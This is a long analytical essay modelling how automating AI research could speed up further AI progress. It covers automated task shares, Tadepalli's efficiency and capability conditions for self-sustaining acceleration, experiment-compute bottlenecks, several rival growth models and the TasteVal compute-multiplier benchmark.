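The index must describe hours of work, not the number of tasks. A 16-hour task contains twice as many hours as an eight-hour task, but each counts as one task, so long tasks make up a larger share of the hours than of the tasks. For a Pareto distribution, the index for hours is exactly one lower than the index for the number of tasks. Tadepalli defines the index, k, for hours. If 1.31 instead described the number of tasks, the index for hours would be 0.31, and each doubling would automate only 19 percent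 of the remaining work.

### Testing the conversion

Owen's interviews suggest that longer tasks are not always harder for AI. Monitoring training runs takes a lot of time but seemed relatively easy to automate, whereas high-level planning seemed hard despite taking little time. If the ten-task team's 40 hours of deciding consisted of eighty half-hour judgements, they would all count as automated under an eight-hour horizon, even if AI made most of them badly.

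The sharp limit at the horizon is another simplification. In a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, which Tadepalli cites, AI has a constant chance of failing for each unit of human time a task takes, so its chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. An AI with a 50 percent horizon of 32 hours would succeed at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 10 hours. With k at 1.31 and the table's distribution of work, the human-only share is 8 percent if AI must succeed 50 percent of the time and 36 percent if it must succeed 80 percent of the time.

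Tadepalli points out that the horizons for 50 and 80 percent success have doubled equally fast, so choosing between them doesn't affect how quickly the human-only share shrinks. That is a good defence of the growth rate, but estimating α today still requires choosing a success rate. A failure rate of one in two may be acceptable when a person or a test can quickly spot a bad result, but not when a mistake could waste a week of computation. Anthropic's Economic Index report similarly argues that, for ordinary jobs, success rates give a more accurate picture of which tasks AI might automate.

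METR's tasks also have to represent the work of a real laboratory. Epoch AI contrasts adapting a small language model with coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code and with no clear criterion for success. The benchmarks behind the time horizon miss much of that complexity. Lorica (2026) raised a similar doubt about METR's assessment of Anthropic in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, because much of the assessment's evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

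Measuring longer tasks should help, but timing a months-long project means paying people for months of work. METR's evaluators face a related difficulty with AI systems, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If real research contains more very long tasks than the benchmark does, the true k is lower and automation will be slower than the main estimate implies.

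Tasks limited by computing power cause a different problem. A researcher might spend ten minutes launching an experiment that then occupies 100 chips for six days. The conversion treats this as a ten-minute task, which AI automates early and which adds almost nothing to total human hours. A laboratory could therefore automate 99 percent of its human work and still be unable to run more experiments.

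Since Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, its α belongs in the inner function of a nested model, with the other cognitive work. An AI that could do a month-long project might still have to wait for chips to run its experiments. Owen's interviewees mentioned the computing power such agents need as one possible obstacle to using them.

### When the tasks themselves change

The automated share depends on how the work is divided into tasks. If AI can only do tasks that would take a person up to eight hours, a 40-hour project treated as a single task counts as entirely human. But if a person spends four hours dividing the project into small pieces and putting the results together, and AI does the other 36 hours' worth of work, the project is 90 percent automated, even though the AI has not changed.

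Epoch AI's rule is to split a task if its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. It also used finer divisions for work that needs taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about whether AI can do it. The rule is sensible, but it makes the list of tasks depend on a forecast about AI. Keeping the same list for several years would at least make the trend in the automated share meaningful. Recording who divides the work into tasks would still be important, because a project can't run without people until AI also does that division well.

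The automated share is harder to define when AI leads people to take on new tasks. In Anthropic's 2025 survey of its staff, 27 percent of the work done with Claude's help would not have been done otherwise, according to Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic*. Engineers revived abandoned ideas and built dashboards that hadn't been worth the effort before. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected to measuring the fraction of work that AI does, on the grounds that having AI changes what work a company does.

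Suppose the AI in the ten-task team also does work that would have taken people another 100 hours, but that nobody would have bothered to do. The AI's share of the total rises to 160 of 200 hours' worth of work, or 80 percent, while α for the original tasks stays at 60 percent. The 80 percent figure would be misleading if the extra work were mostly rarely used dashboards.

People also get new tasks. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees had turned to "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. An old task list would omit this work, so α could approach 100 percent while people were still fully occupied and limiting the research. A list used to predict research speed should therefore include any new task that the research requires. Optional new work matters less, because the laboratory can drop it when people run short of time.

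AI might also do research in a way that no list of human tasks describes. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo that summarizes a project's main findings. People need such memos to inform their colleagues, but AI systems may have other ways to share what they learn. A low rating for writing memos would then point to a bottleneck that no longer existed.

An evaluator who tracks only α could also miss a considerable speedup in research. Once AI matches people at a task, further improvement at that task can't raise α. Tadepalli treats an AI that chooses research directions better than the best human researchers as more efficient at that task, not as having automated more. To detect the speedup, an evaluator would have to measure how fast the algorithms themselves improve.

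## How research speed depends on the automated share

Kwa's formula turns an automated share of 90 percent into ten times as much research labour because it assumes that AI always has enough capacity for the tasks it can do. A laboratory that could run only a few agents would gain far less. Karthik Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) drops that assumption and calculates research labour from both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labour available to do them.

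### Dividing the tasks

The model has a continuum of research tasks, numbered from 0 to 1, and AI can do the ones up to α. The laboratory has L researchers, who can do any task. It also has AI labour X, measured as the number of researchers who would get as much done on the tasks AI can do. The tasks are complements, so the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1.

Simpler models treat AI as extra researchers who can do any task, but less productively. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In a task-based model, extra copies of an AI don't help with a task that none of them can do.

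The laboratory gets the most research done if AI labour covers its tasks evenly, which gives each of them X/α, and people cover the rest evenly, which gives each of those L/(1−α). The CES function then combines the two groups:

R = [α·(X/α)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)·(L/(1−α))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research labour, measured in researchers working without AI, so R/L is researcher uplift. R/L is also research speed if chips for experiments are plentiful and extra researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

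This formula holds as long as each of AI's tasks gets more work than each of people's tasks, which is true when α is below X/(L+X). People then have no reason to help with AI's tasks, because an hour of their time adds more on tasks that get less work. Above this threshold, AI's tasks would get less work each than people's tasks, so researchers return to them until every task gets the same amount. Research labour is then L + X.

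With unlimited AI labour, the first term in the formula vanishes and researcher uplift reaches a ceiling of

(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

This is the same formula as the ceiling for a human bottleneck, with the human-only share in place of s. At σ = 0 it equals 1/(1−α), which is Kwa's formula. The next table compares the ceiling with the uplift from limited amounts of AI labour.

| Automated share | Ceiling, σ = 0 | Ceiling, σ = 0.5 | X = 10L, σ = 0.5 | X = 100L, σ = 0.5 |
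|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 11 | 55 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 11 | 101 |

In the column for X = 10L, automating half the tasks gives each of AI's tasks ten times as much work as each of the people's, and uplift is 3.6, already close to the ceiling of 4. At 90 percent, uplift is 11. The threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent, and a larger automated share adds nothing beyond it. At 99 percent, each human-only task would get about ten times as much work as each automated one if people stayed off AI's tasks, so most of the researchers go back to work that AI could do. Such a laboratory might report that AI can do 99 percent of its research while people still do a large part of it, because there isn't enough AI labour for all the tasks AI can do.

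The ceiling is therefore a poor guide to how much a laboratory gains unless AI labour is very plentiful. With 99 percent of tasks automated and σ = 0.5, the ceiling is a 10,000-fold speedup, but a laboratory with a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour gets only a 101-fold speedup.

Adding AI labour increases research speed much more when a larger share of tasks is automated. Increasing AI labour from X = 10L to X = 100L raises uplift by 9 percent when half the tasks are automated, but about fivefold when 90 percent are. A company whose agents can do only half of its research should therefore try to make them more capable before it makes them cheaper.

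These amounts of AI labour are plausible. Epoch AI's memory estimates implied that a large laboratory could run roughly 110 to 570 agents per researcher, but only if every chip ran agents instead of experiments. If each agent did a tenth as much as a person on the tasks it can do, X would be between 11L and 57L.

### Two conditions for lasting acceleration

When AI does more of the research, it also helps produce the next AI. In Tadepalli's model, both the automated share and AI labour rise with the level of AI technology, A:

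dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

1 − α = A^(−μ)

X ∝ A^η

The first equation is the one used earlier for constant-compute models, with 1−β in place of φ and a constant δ for research productivity. The higher β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find. As before, λ allows for duplicated work. A one percent rise in A shrinks the human-only share by μ percent and raises AI labour by η percent. The numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed, so AI labour can grow only if AI does more work per chip.

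The growth rate of A is δ·R^λ·A^(−β). It keeps rising only if research labour, after the allowance for duplication, grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Two limits hold research labour back. It can't exceed L + X, which in the long run rises by η percent for each percent of A. Nor can it exceed the ceiling, which rises by μ/(1−σ) percent. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both

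λη > β (the efficiency condition)

and

λμ/(1−σ) > β (the capability condition)

A hypothetical example shows why each condition is not enough on its own. AI can do half the tasks at the start, and X = 10L, σ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5. η is 1 if efficiency improves and 0 if it doesn't, and μ is 1 if capability improves and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives the growth rate of A relative to its starting value.

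| What improves | After A has risen tenfold | After A has risen a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| AI efficiency only | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Automated share only | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Both | 2.9 | 5.0 |

Efficiency gains alone add little here because people still do half the tasks. A hundred times as much AI labour only raises researcher uplift from 3.6 to its ceiling of 4. This is the Baumol effect, and it would appear at any fixed automated share, though later if the share were higher.

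A rising automated share helps more at first, raising uplift from 3.6 to 11, but the benefit then runs out. The laboratory has the same number of researchers and the same amount of AI labour as before, now spread over all the tasks, while each new idea takes more effort than the last. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth. Like the fixed number of researchers in standard growth models, a fixed number of automated researchers can't keep technology growing at a constant rate when ideas get harder to find.

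When the automated share and computing power both increase, each removes the limit on the other. In the model, progress can then accelerate even though the share of tasks that only humans can do never quite reaches zero. The acceleration depends on how fast that share shrinks.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* assumes that AI has already fully automated AI development and examines whether software improves faster than the required research effort grows. It concludes that this is probably the case, and that far more advanced systems could then follow within months on a fixed stock of chips. Because no tasks are reserved for humans, there is no ceiling on research speed, and only the efficiency condition remains. This simplifies the test, but it can't show whether acceleration would begin while people still do part of the work.

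### How strong the feedback has been

μ, η, β and λ are hard to observe, so the usual method, described by Epoch AI, relies on growth rates, which are easier to observe. If algorithm quality has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it, the returns to research are high enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas once algorithms themselves do the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies this method to each condition separately, using two measures of returns that each have to exceed 1. The efficiency returns are the number of times AI efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and the capability returns are the number of times the ceiling on research labour doubles for the same increase in effort.

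Tadepalli combined four estimates to get efficiency growth of 0.92 log points a year, which means that AI does about 2.5 times as much work with the same computation each year. Research staff at leading companies grew by about 0.86 log points a year, multiplying by about 2.4 each year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

For capability, the conversion from time horizon to automated share implies that growth due to software alone shrinks the human-only share by 1.16 log points a year. To allow for complementary tasks, the condition divides this rate by 1−σ, with σ set at 0.61, the default in *GATE*. The capability returns come to 3.45, so each doubling of research effort shrinks the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

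At these rates, efficiency soon becomes the limit. Suppose a laboratory starts with half its tasks automated, X = 10L and σ = 0.5, and keeps its chips and staff fixed. If both trends continued, researcher uplift would rise from 3.6 to 19 after one year, 60 after two and 157 after three. Uplift grows more than fivefold in the first year, mostly because the automated share rises, but 2.6-fold in the third, barely more than the growth in AI labour.

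All six inputs to these calculations are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence.

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of the draws. Tadepalli rightly warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, because the figure depends on how wide the ranges are and which estimates go into them. The 95 percent interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns, so each condition could hold or fail.

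The weakest input is the growth in efficiency. Half of its weight comes from the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science benchmark, measured over less than two years. The other half comes from three estimates based on training. In two of them, the computation needed for a given result halved every eight or nine months. In the third, improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on larger scale added up to only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

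The efficiency returns would be about 1.26 without the third estimate and about 0.1 on that estimate alone. The third estimate may deserve more than its one-sixth weight, because a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can't keep enlarging its training runs to benefit from methods that work best at scale. But it measures gains in training, and the model needs gains in running AI.

Earlier studies leave the returns to software research uncertain, with central estimates that Tadepalli puts at 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24 percent for learning all five other inputs. Acceleration sustained itself in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

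The capability estimate rests on little data, although it looks safer. The value of the task-length index, k, is determined by the 15 tasks, out of 96, that took people longer than four hours. Fitting k to every task longer than one hour lowers it from 1.31 to 0.52 and lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. If the tasks also had to be combined in fixed proportions, the returns would be about 0.5 and the capability condition would fail.

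In this model, better work on a task that AI can already do counts as greater efficiency. Enough mediocre attempts at choosing a research direction are therefore as good as one excellent choice, much as enough students could replace Radford in the models Tadepalli criticises. This assumption is easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. It is probably close to true for writing code that tests can check, but it may be badly wrong for judgement. If so, the growth of AI labour overstates what the laboratory gains.

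### Adding the chips that run experiments

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* deliberately leaves out experiment compute, though it calls this one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Its model describes what AI labour can contribute, and the paper leaves the other uses of chips to later work. A nested model can add experiment compute, with R as the labour in the outer function.

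If the supply of chips for experiments is fixed and the Cobb-Douglas exponents are 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for chips, the 11-fold uplift at X = 10L makes research 11^0.55, or about 3.7, times as fast. The effect is larger if chips and labour are stronger complements.

| Automated share, with X = 10L | Researcher uplift | Research speed, outer elasticity 1 | Research speed, outer elasticity 0.5 |
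|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 11 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 11 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

Raising the automated share of tasks from half to nine-tenths triples research labour, but makes research only 1.8 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas and 1.2 times as fast with the lower elasticity.

Fixed experiment compute also makes both conditions for acceleration harder to meet. Tadepalli's range partly accounts for this. Its upper value for the growth of research inputs, 1.15 log points a year, includes experiment compute, which grew 3.7-fold a year. Dividing by 1.15 instead of 0.86 lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80, because counting compute means past progress took more input than staff numbers alone suggest.

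That correction covers only the past. In a future with fixed chips, labour is the only input that still grows, and its exponent reduces the effect of that growth. With an exponent of 0.55, and experiment compute having grown 3.7-fold a year, the formulas become

efficiency returns = 0.55·0.92 / (0.55·0.86 + 0.45·1.31) = 0.48

capability returns = 0.55·(1.16/0.39) / (0.55·0.86 + 0.45·1.31) = 1.5

The capability condition still holds at the central estimates, but the efficiency condition now clearly fails. Meeting it would require the work AI does per chip to multiply by about seven each year, instead of 2.5. If the outer elasticity is below 1, no rate of improvement in AI labour is enough, because a fixed number of chips caps research effort.

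The calculation assumes that each experiment keeps needing the same amount of computing power. If experiments come to need less, the same chips can run more of them each year, and the returns are higher than 0.48. Still, a result that is almost exactly at the threshold when experiments are left out can't be good evidence of self-sustaining acceleration once they are included.

It also isn't evidence that progress will stay slow. Two METR researchers, in a July 2026 note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that shortages of experiments, data, training compute or inference compute could make an acceleration fade. They don't find the evidence for any of these shortages overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also call their own parameter estimates very loose.

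### When slow tasks stay with people

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach a much more cautious conclusion from a similar starting point. Their model covers the whole economy. Either people or machines can do each task, and both improve at it, but machines improve faster. Firms switch a task to machines once machines become cheaper than people. Since the two cost the same at the moment of the switch, the gain comes only afterwards, as productivity at the task grows at the machines' faster rate.

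The model has been applied to American economic history. In the main estimate, machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at the same tasks. If the set of automated tasks had stayed fixed from 1950, while everything else improved as it actually did, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would have been lost. The Baumol effect limits the growth that comes from better machines for the same tasks, and past growth has depended on using machines for new tasks.

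For the historical data, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the smallest gap between machine and human improvement consistent with the data falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The evidence that machines improved faster than people is therefore weaker than the headline figure suggests, though the claim is plausible.

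For the future, they first ask what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs. Output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinite productivity there would raise output by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5. If machines took over cognitive work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, the paper's preferred value.

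The exponent is σ/(1−σ) rather than the 1/(1−σ) in Tadepalli's ceiling because the formula holds the other tasks at their old level. The exponents for a fixed cluster and a human bottleneck differed in the same way. At a share of 95 percent and σ = 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if no workers change tasks, but 72-fold if all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. The lower figure may suit the wider economy in the short run, because freed programmers can't easily become nurses or electricians. Researchers in a laboratory can move from coding to analysis within a week, so the higher figure fits better there.

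Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread, with new ideas making machines better and automation making ideas easier to produce. The long run depends on the last tasks:

- If people always keep some of them, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. The model puts this at 0.5 percent a year, a figure the two economists chose by introspection.
- If machines take over every task by some date, growth becomes explosive.
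- If the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, either can happen.

The third case is the one Tadepalli assumes for AI research, and the two conditions say which outcome follows there.

Growth starts slowly even when it eventually explodes. If machines keep improving at the typical pace for private business, American growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at today's growth rate. The three cases look almost identical for the next 75 years. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes can become infinite, but not until around 2060.

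Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take such weak links. They also disagree about how soon automation will come. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner than they allow, and growth to reach at least 30 percent as a result.

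Their slow forecast applies only partly to AI research. The tasks they expect people to keep for decades include calming a patient with dementia, rewiring a house and running a kindergarten. A laboratory doesn't need any of these to improve its algorithms. Its last human tasks are more likely to be setting priorities and judging results, which people may not keep doing for nearly as long.

### When automation outruns the bottleneck

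Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors in which better technology in one makes research in the others more productive. Automation strengthens this feedback loop and also an economic one, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither would do so alone.

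In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI automates all of software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. The result holds even with bottlenecks between tasks, provided automation advances fast enough.

This proviso has the same effect as Tadepalli's capability condition, because a bottleneck that shrinks quickly enough doesn't stop growth from accelerating. However, the six years start when software research is already fully automated, so they exclude the time needed to get there, which is what the automated share is supposed to track.

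The economic feedback matters most for the supply of chips. Research at a laboratory with a fixed cluster can stop accelerating because the laboratory can't run enough experiments. If AI also raises income and improves hardware research, companies can buy more and better chips, which eases the shortage. This takes years because it requires new factories and power plants. So Davidson and colleagues may be right about explosive growth over a decade, even if software progress on a fixed cluster stalls within that decade.

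### When AI does everything and chips are scarce

Suppose instead that AI can do every task. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that the computing power AI needs for each kind of work, including scientific work, eventually settles at a fixed, finite amount above zero. That amount may be very small for some work and very large for other work. The paper also assumes that the supply of computing power keeps growing.

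The chapter divides work into bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, and supplementary work, which doesn't need to expand for the economy to grow. Computing power eventually takes over all the bottleneck work. If it did only some, that part would keep expanding while the part done by people stayed the same, and moving some chips to the human part would raise output. People may keep doing supplementary work, since using chips for it might cost more than it is worth.

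People and chips then simply add up, as L and X do above Tadepalli's threshold. Each person is worth the computing power that would replace them, a shrinking fraction of the total. For science, the model gives

growth rate of technology = constant·Q·Z^(−β)

where Z is the level of technology, Q is the computing power used for research once the human contribution has become negligible, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For growth to be steady, Z^β has to rise as fast as Q, which gives

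growth rate of technology = (growth rate of computing power)/β

If research compute quadrupled every year, technology would also improve fourfold a year at β = 1, and twofold a year at β = 2. This growth would be far faster than today's, but it wouldn't keep accelerating unless the growth of computing power also accelerated.

Restrepo's model has no bottleneck that needs people, but it produces no explosion because AI eventually stops becoming more efficient. In Tadepalli's terms, the automated share is 100 percent, but η is zero in the long run, so the efficiency condition fails. Restrepo assumes this limit on efficiency without deriving it, and also takes the growth of computing power as given. The limit seems too strict for the next few years, since the efficiency of running AI has been improving very quickly. It suits experiments better, because a test that requires training a model of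 a certain size needs a certain amount of computation, whoever designed it.

### When agents reach only the easier improvements

People who use research agents often notice that the agents find real improvements to algorithms that experts have already worked on, and then stop finding any. The models so far leave this out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the agent to a short robot in an orchard that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree.

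Let a fraction b of all possible improvements be within the agents' reach, while people can find all of them. Agents and people find remaining improvements at the rates r_A and r_H per dollar, and the laboratory spends x_A and x_H on them. Then

share left to find = b·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−b)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

Suppose agents can reach 60 percent of the improvements and find each one for a tenth of what it costs people, so that r_A = 10 and r_H = 1. The laboratory has one unit of money to spend.

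| Spending | Improvements found |
|---|---|
| All on people | 63% |
| All on agents | 60% |
| 0.26 on agents, then 0.74 on people | 79% |

With the first 0.26 spent on them, agents find 56 percent of the improvements, whereas people would have found 23 percent with the same money. By then the agents have found most of what they can, and people would find more with the next dollar. The best plan is therefore to use agents first and then return to human researchers until a better model comes out.

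For this reason, one agent can be as good as one researcher for a week while two agents are much worse than two researchers. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could match somewhere between a week and a month of professional work on an optimisation problem. In one experiment, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 worked and together improved training speed by 11 percent, but Karpathy didn't consider them novel research. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, people devised a new training method that cut the time by 21 percent, while two changes made with AI help saved about 1 percent each.

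These cases show that a model could have a large one-time effect without a lasting one. They involve only small models and a few problems, and agents released since then may do much better. The contest also compares some of the best human contributions with ordinary contributions from agents, although many human records came from shallow changes too, such as using a newer version of a software library.

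In this model, each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress instead of a permanent rise in speed. Progress can still continue without human help if the improvements each generation finds make the next one capable enough to find even more. For this to happen, each doubling of the agents' time horizon has to bring enough improvements for more than one further doubling. Whether it does depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the agents' present reach, which nobody has measured.

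The condition resembles Tadepalli's capability condition, but Cunningham and Shetty have no efficiency condition because they treat agents as plentiful. The capability condition held in 85 percent of Tadepalli's draws, and both conditions held in 49 percent, so someone who thinks AI labour is already abundant should be considerably more confident of acceleration. Like Tadepalli, Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that they leave out the scarce computing power that experiments need.

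### The premise that divides the models

In all five models, speeding up the easy tasks isn't enough. The models differ in what happens to the slowest essential tasks in research or the wider economy.

| Model | What happens to the slowest necessary tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | People keep a share that shrinks as AI improves | Lasting acceleration if the share shrinks fast enough and AI gets cheaper fast enough |
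| Jones and Tonetti | Slowly improving people keep many of them for decades | Growth rises slowly, even if it later explodes |
| Davidson and colleagues | Automation can reach them quickly | Explosive growth despite bottlenecks |
| Restrepo | AI does them at a fixed cost in computing power | Progress follows the growth of compute |
| Cunningham and Shetty | They are out of reach until better agents arrive | One-time jumps, which can become self-sustaining |

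Most of this disagreement concerns tasks that people do now and AI might do later. Evidence about AI's capabilities should gradually resolve it, since a laboratory can observe whether people still set its research priorities. The chips needed for experiments are a separate constraint, and Restrepo's premise fits them best. Even a fully automated laboratory with plenty of AI labour could speed up its research only by getting more chips or learning more from each one.

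## Whether better thinking can reduce the computing power experiments need

The ceilings for a fixed cluster all assume that each finding takes a roughly fixed amount of experiment compute. If 1,000 chips can run 50 experiments a month and one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, the laboratory finds five improvements a month, however much its researchers think. But good researchers choose experiments that work more often, and they sometimes learn from a small run what others learn from a large one. If AI becomes much better at this, it could ease the bottleneck without more chips.

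### How savings enter the formulas

Write C for the chip-hours a cluster provides each month, c for the chip-hours an average experiment uses, and p for the fraction of experiments that lead to an improvement. Then

improvements per month = C·p/c

Better thinking can raise p or lower c. The factor by which p/c rises, e, is the task speed-up for the compute-bound task. A laboratory with e = 2 gets as much from its cluster as it used to get from one twice as large. In the project on text ordering, AI cut the total time from 20 days to 10.2, including eight days for the run. If a better design also halved the run time, the project would take 6.2 days, and its speed-up would rise from 2.0 to 3.2.

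There are at least four ways to raise e. The examples in the table start from ten ideas, one of which works.

| Way of saving compute | Invented example | e |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better experiments | Two ideas in ten work instead of one | 2.0 |
| Testing at small scale | Ten runs at a tenth of full size pick out three ideas for full-size runs, including the one that works | 2.5 |
| Stopping bad runs early | The team recognises six of the nine failures a third of the way through | 1.7 |
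| Writing faster training code | Every run needs two thirds of the chip-hours | 1.5 |

The savings partly overlap because better choices leave fewer bad runs to stop. If two ideas in ten work and the team still recognises two thirds of the failures, early stopping saves a factor of 1.6 instead of 1.7. Small tests can also reject good ideas. If they miss the working idea half the time, their e falls from 2.5 to 1.4.

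Choosing better experiments and writing faster code can each save only so much computing power. If one idea in ten works, testing only the ideas that work gives at most a tenfold gain, unless the improvements themselves get bigger. Code can't run faster than the hardware allows. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that is 50 percent efficient, which can at most double in speed.

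In a nested model, e·C replaces C, and the ceiling on a fixed cluster rises in proportion to e. The next table uses the invented laboratory's researcher uplift of 6.2 and a compute weight of 0.45.

| e | Research speed, outer elasticity 0 | Outer elasticity 0.5 | Outer elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

If e rises as much as researcher uplift, research speed rises by the same factor whatever the elasticity, because labour and useful experiments stay in the same proportion. The elasticity, which nobody has measured well, therefore matters most if better thinking saves no computing power.

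### Models and experts with the same chip

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) came close to measuring e directly in *TasteVal*. They gave AI models and human experts the same eight research problems and the same computing power, and compared how much of it each needed to reach a given score. The tasks included choosing training data, training language models and adapting existing ones. In a sample task that they left out of the benchmark, the researcher selects 500 million tokens of text in nine languages, from a pool ten times as large, to train a small model with a fixed design.

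To keep coding skill out of the comparison, the model or expert only described experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for every model and expert. Each attempt had 40 hours of computation on a single Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours of total time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt.

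If the best expert needs 40 hours of computation to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. For the best models at each date, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled about every three months. Final scores relative to the expert's, regardless of how much computation a model used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

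Two researchers with the same chip and the same programmer needed very different amounts of computation for the same result, so the assumption that each finding takes a fixed amount of compute fails in this case. If the multiplier of 2.3 applied across the whole hypothetical laboratory, its research speed would rise from 1.9 to 3.5 at an outer elasticity of 0.5.

It may not hold that widely, because all the tasks come with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the tasks, so models had to build their own measure of progress. The compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 then fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts never attempted the harder version, so their results might have fallen too. Still, about half of the model's efficiency may have depended on the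 clear score.

The benchmark also measures computation done in sequence. A researcher with one chip can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, and doing this well is part of the skill. A company that runs a thousand experiments at once has fewer chances per experiment to learn this way. Halving the chip-hours needed for each of many small independent projects would double the number a cluster can run, but a single large project might save much less.

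Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into two existing forecasts. In the AI Futures model, with Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, the chance that better research taste alone keeps progress accelerating rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it probably overstates the effect, because taste in that model multiplies the whole output of research, while the benchmark's multiplier is equivalent only to having more chips. In the invented laboratory, doubling the whole output raises research speed from 2.7 to 5.5 under Cobb-Douglas, but doubling effective compute raises it only to 3.7.

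The other forecast uses Cunningham and colleagues' model. If AI directs all experiments and no research money goes to people, the benchmark's growth rate makes progress self-sustaining for most plausible values of a key parameter, the return to better AI researchers. If a third of the money still goes to people, progress isn't self-sustaining once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. Anthropic's accounts suggest experiments take at least half. So even very fast gains in taste might not make progress self-sustaining while a company still spends heavily on human researchers.

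### Thinking longer between runs

The 40-hour budget excludes the chips that run a model while it thinks, so part of the saving comes from using inference compute instead of experiment compute. The average attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which at most $100 paid for the H100 and the rest paid for running AI agents, including the one that wrote the code. The average attempt by an expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

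Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the effect of more thinking by requiring Claude Opus 5.0 to keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain, and the cost of an attempt rose by 53 percent. The extra thinking was a poor use of money at this scale, because renting the chip for 38 percent longer would have cost less than $40. But the thinking needn't cost more when an experiment uses 100 chips instead of one, and a saving of the same proportion would then be worth a hundred times as much. Longer thinking should therefore be most worthwhile for experiments that take up much of a cluster, provided it is as useful there as on small ones.

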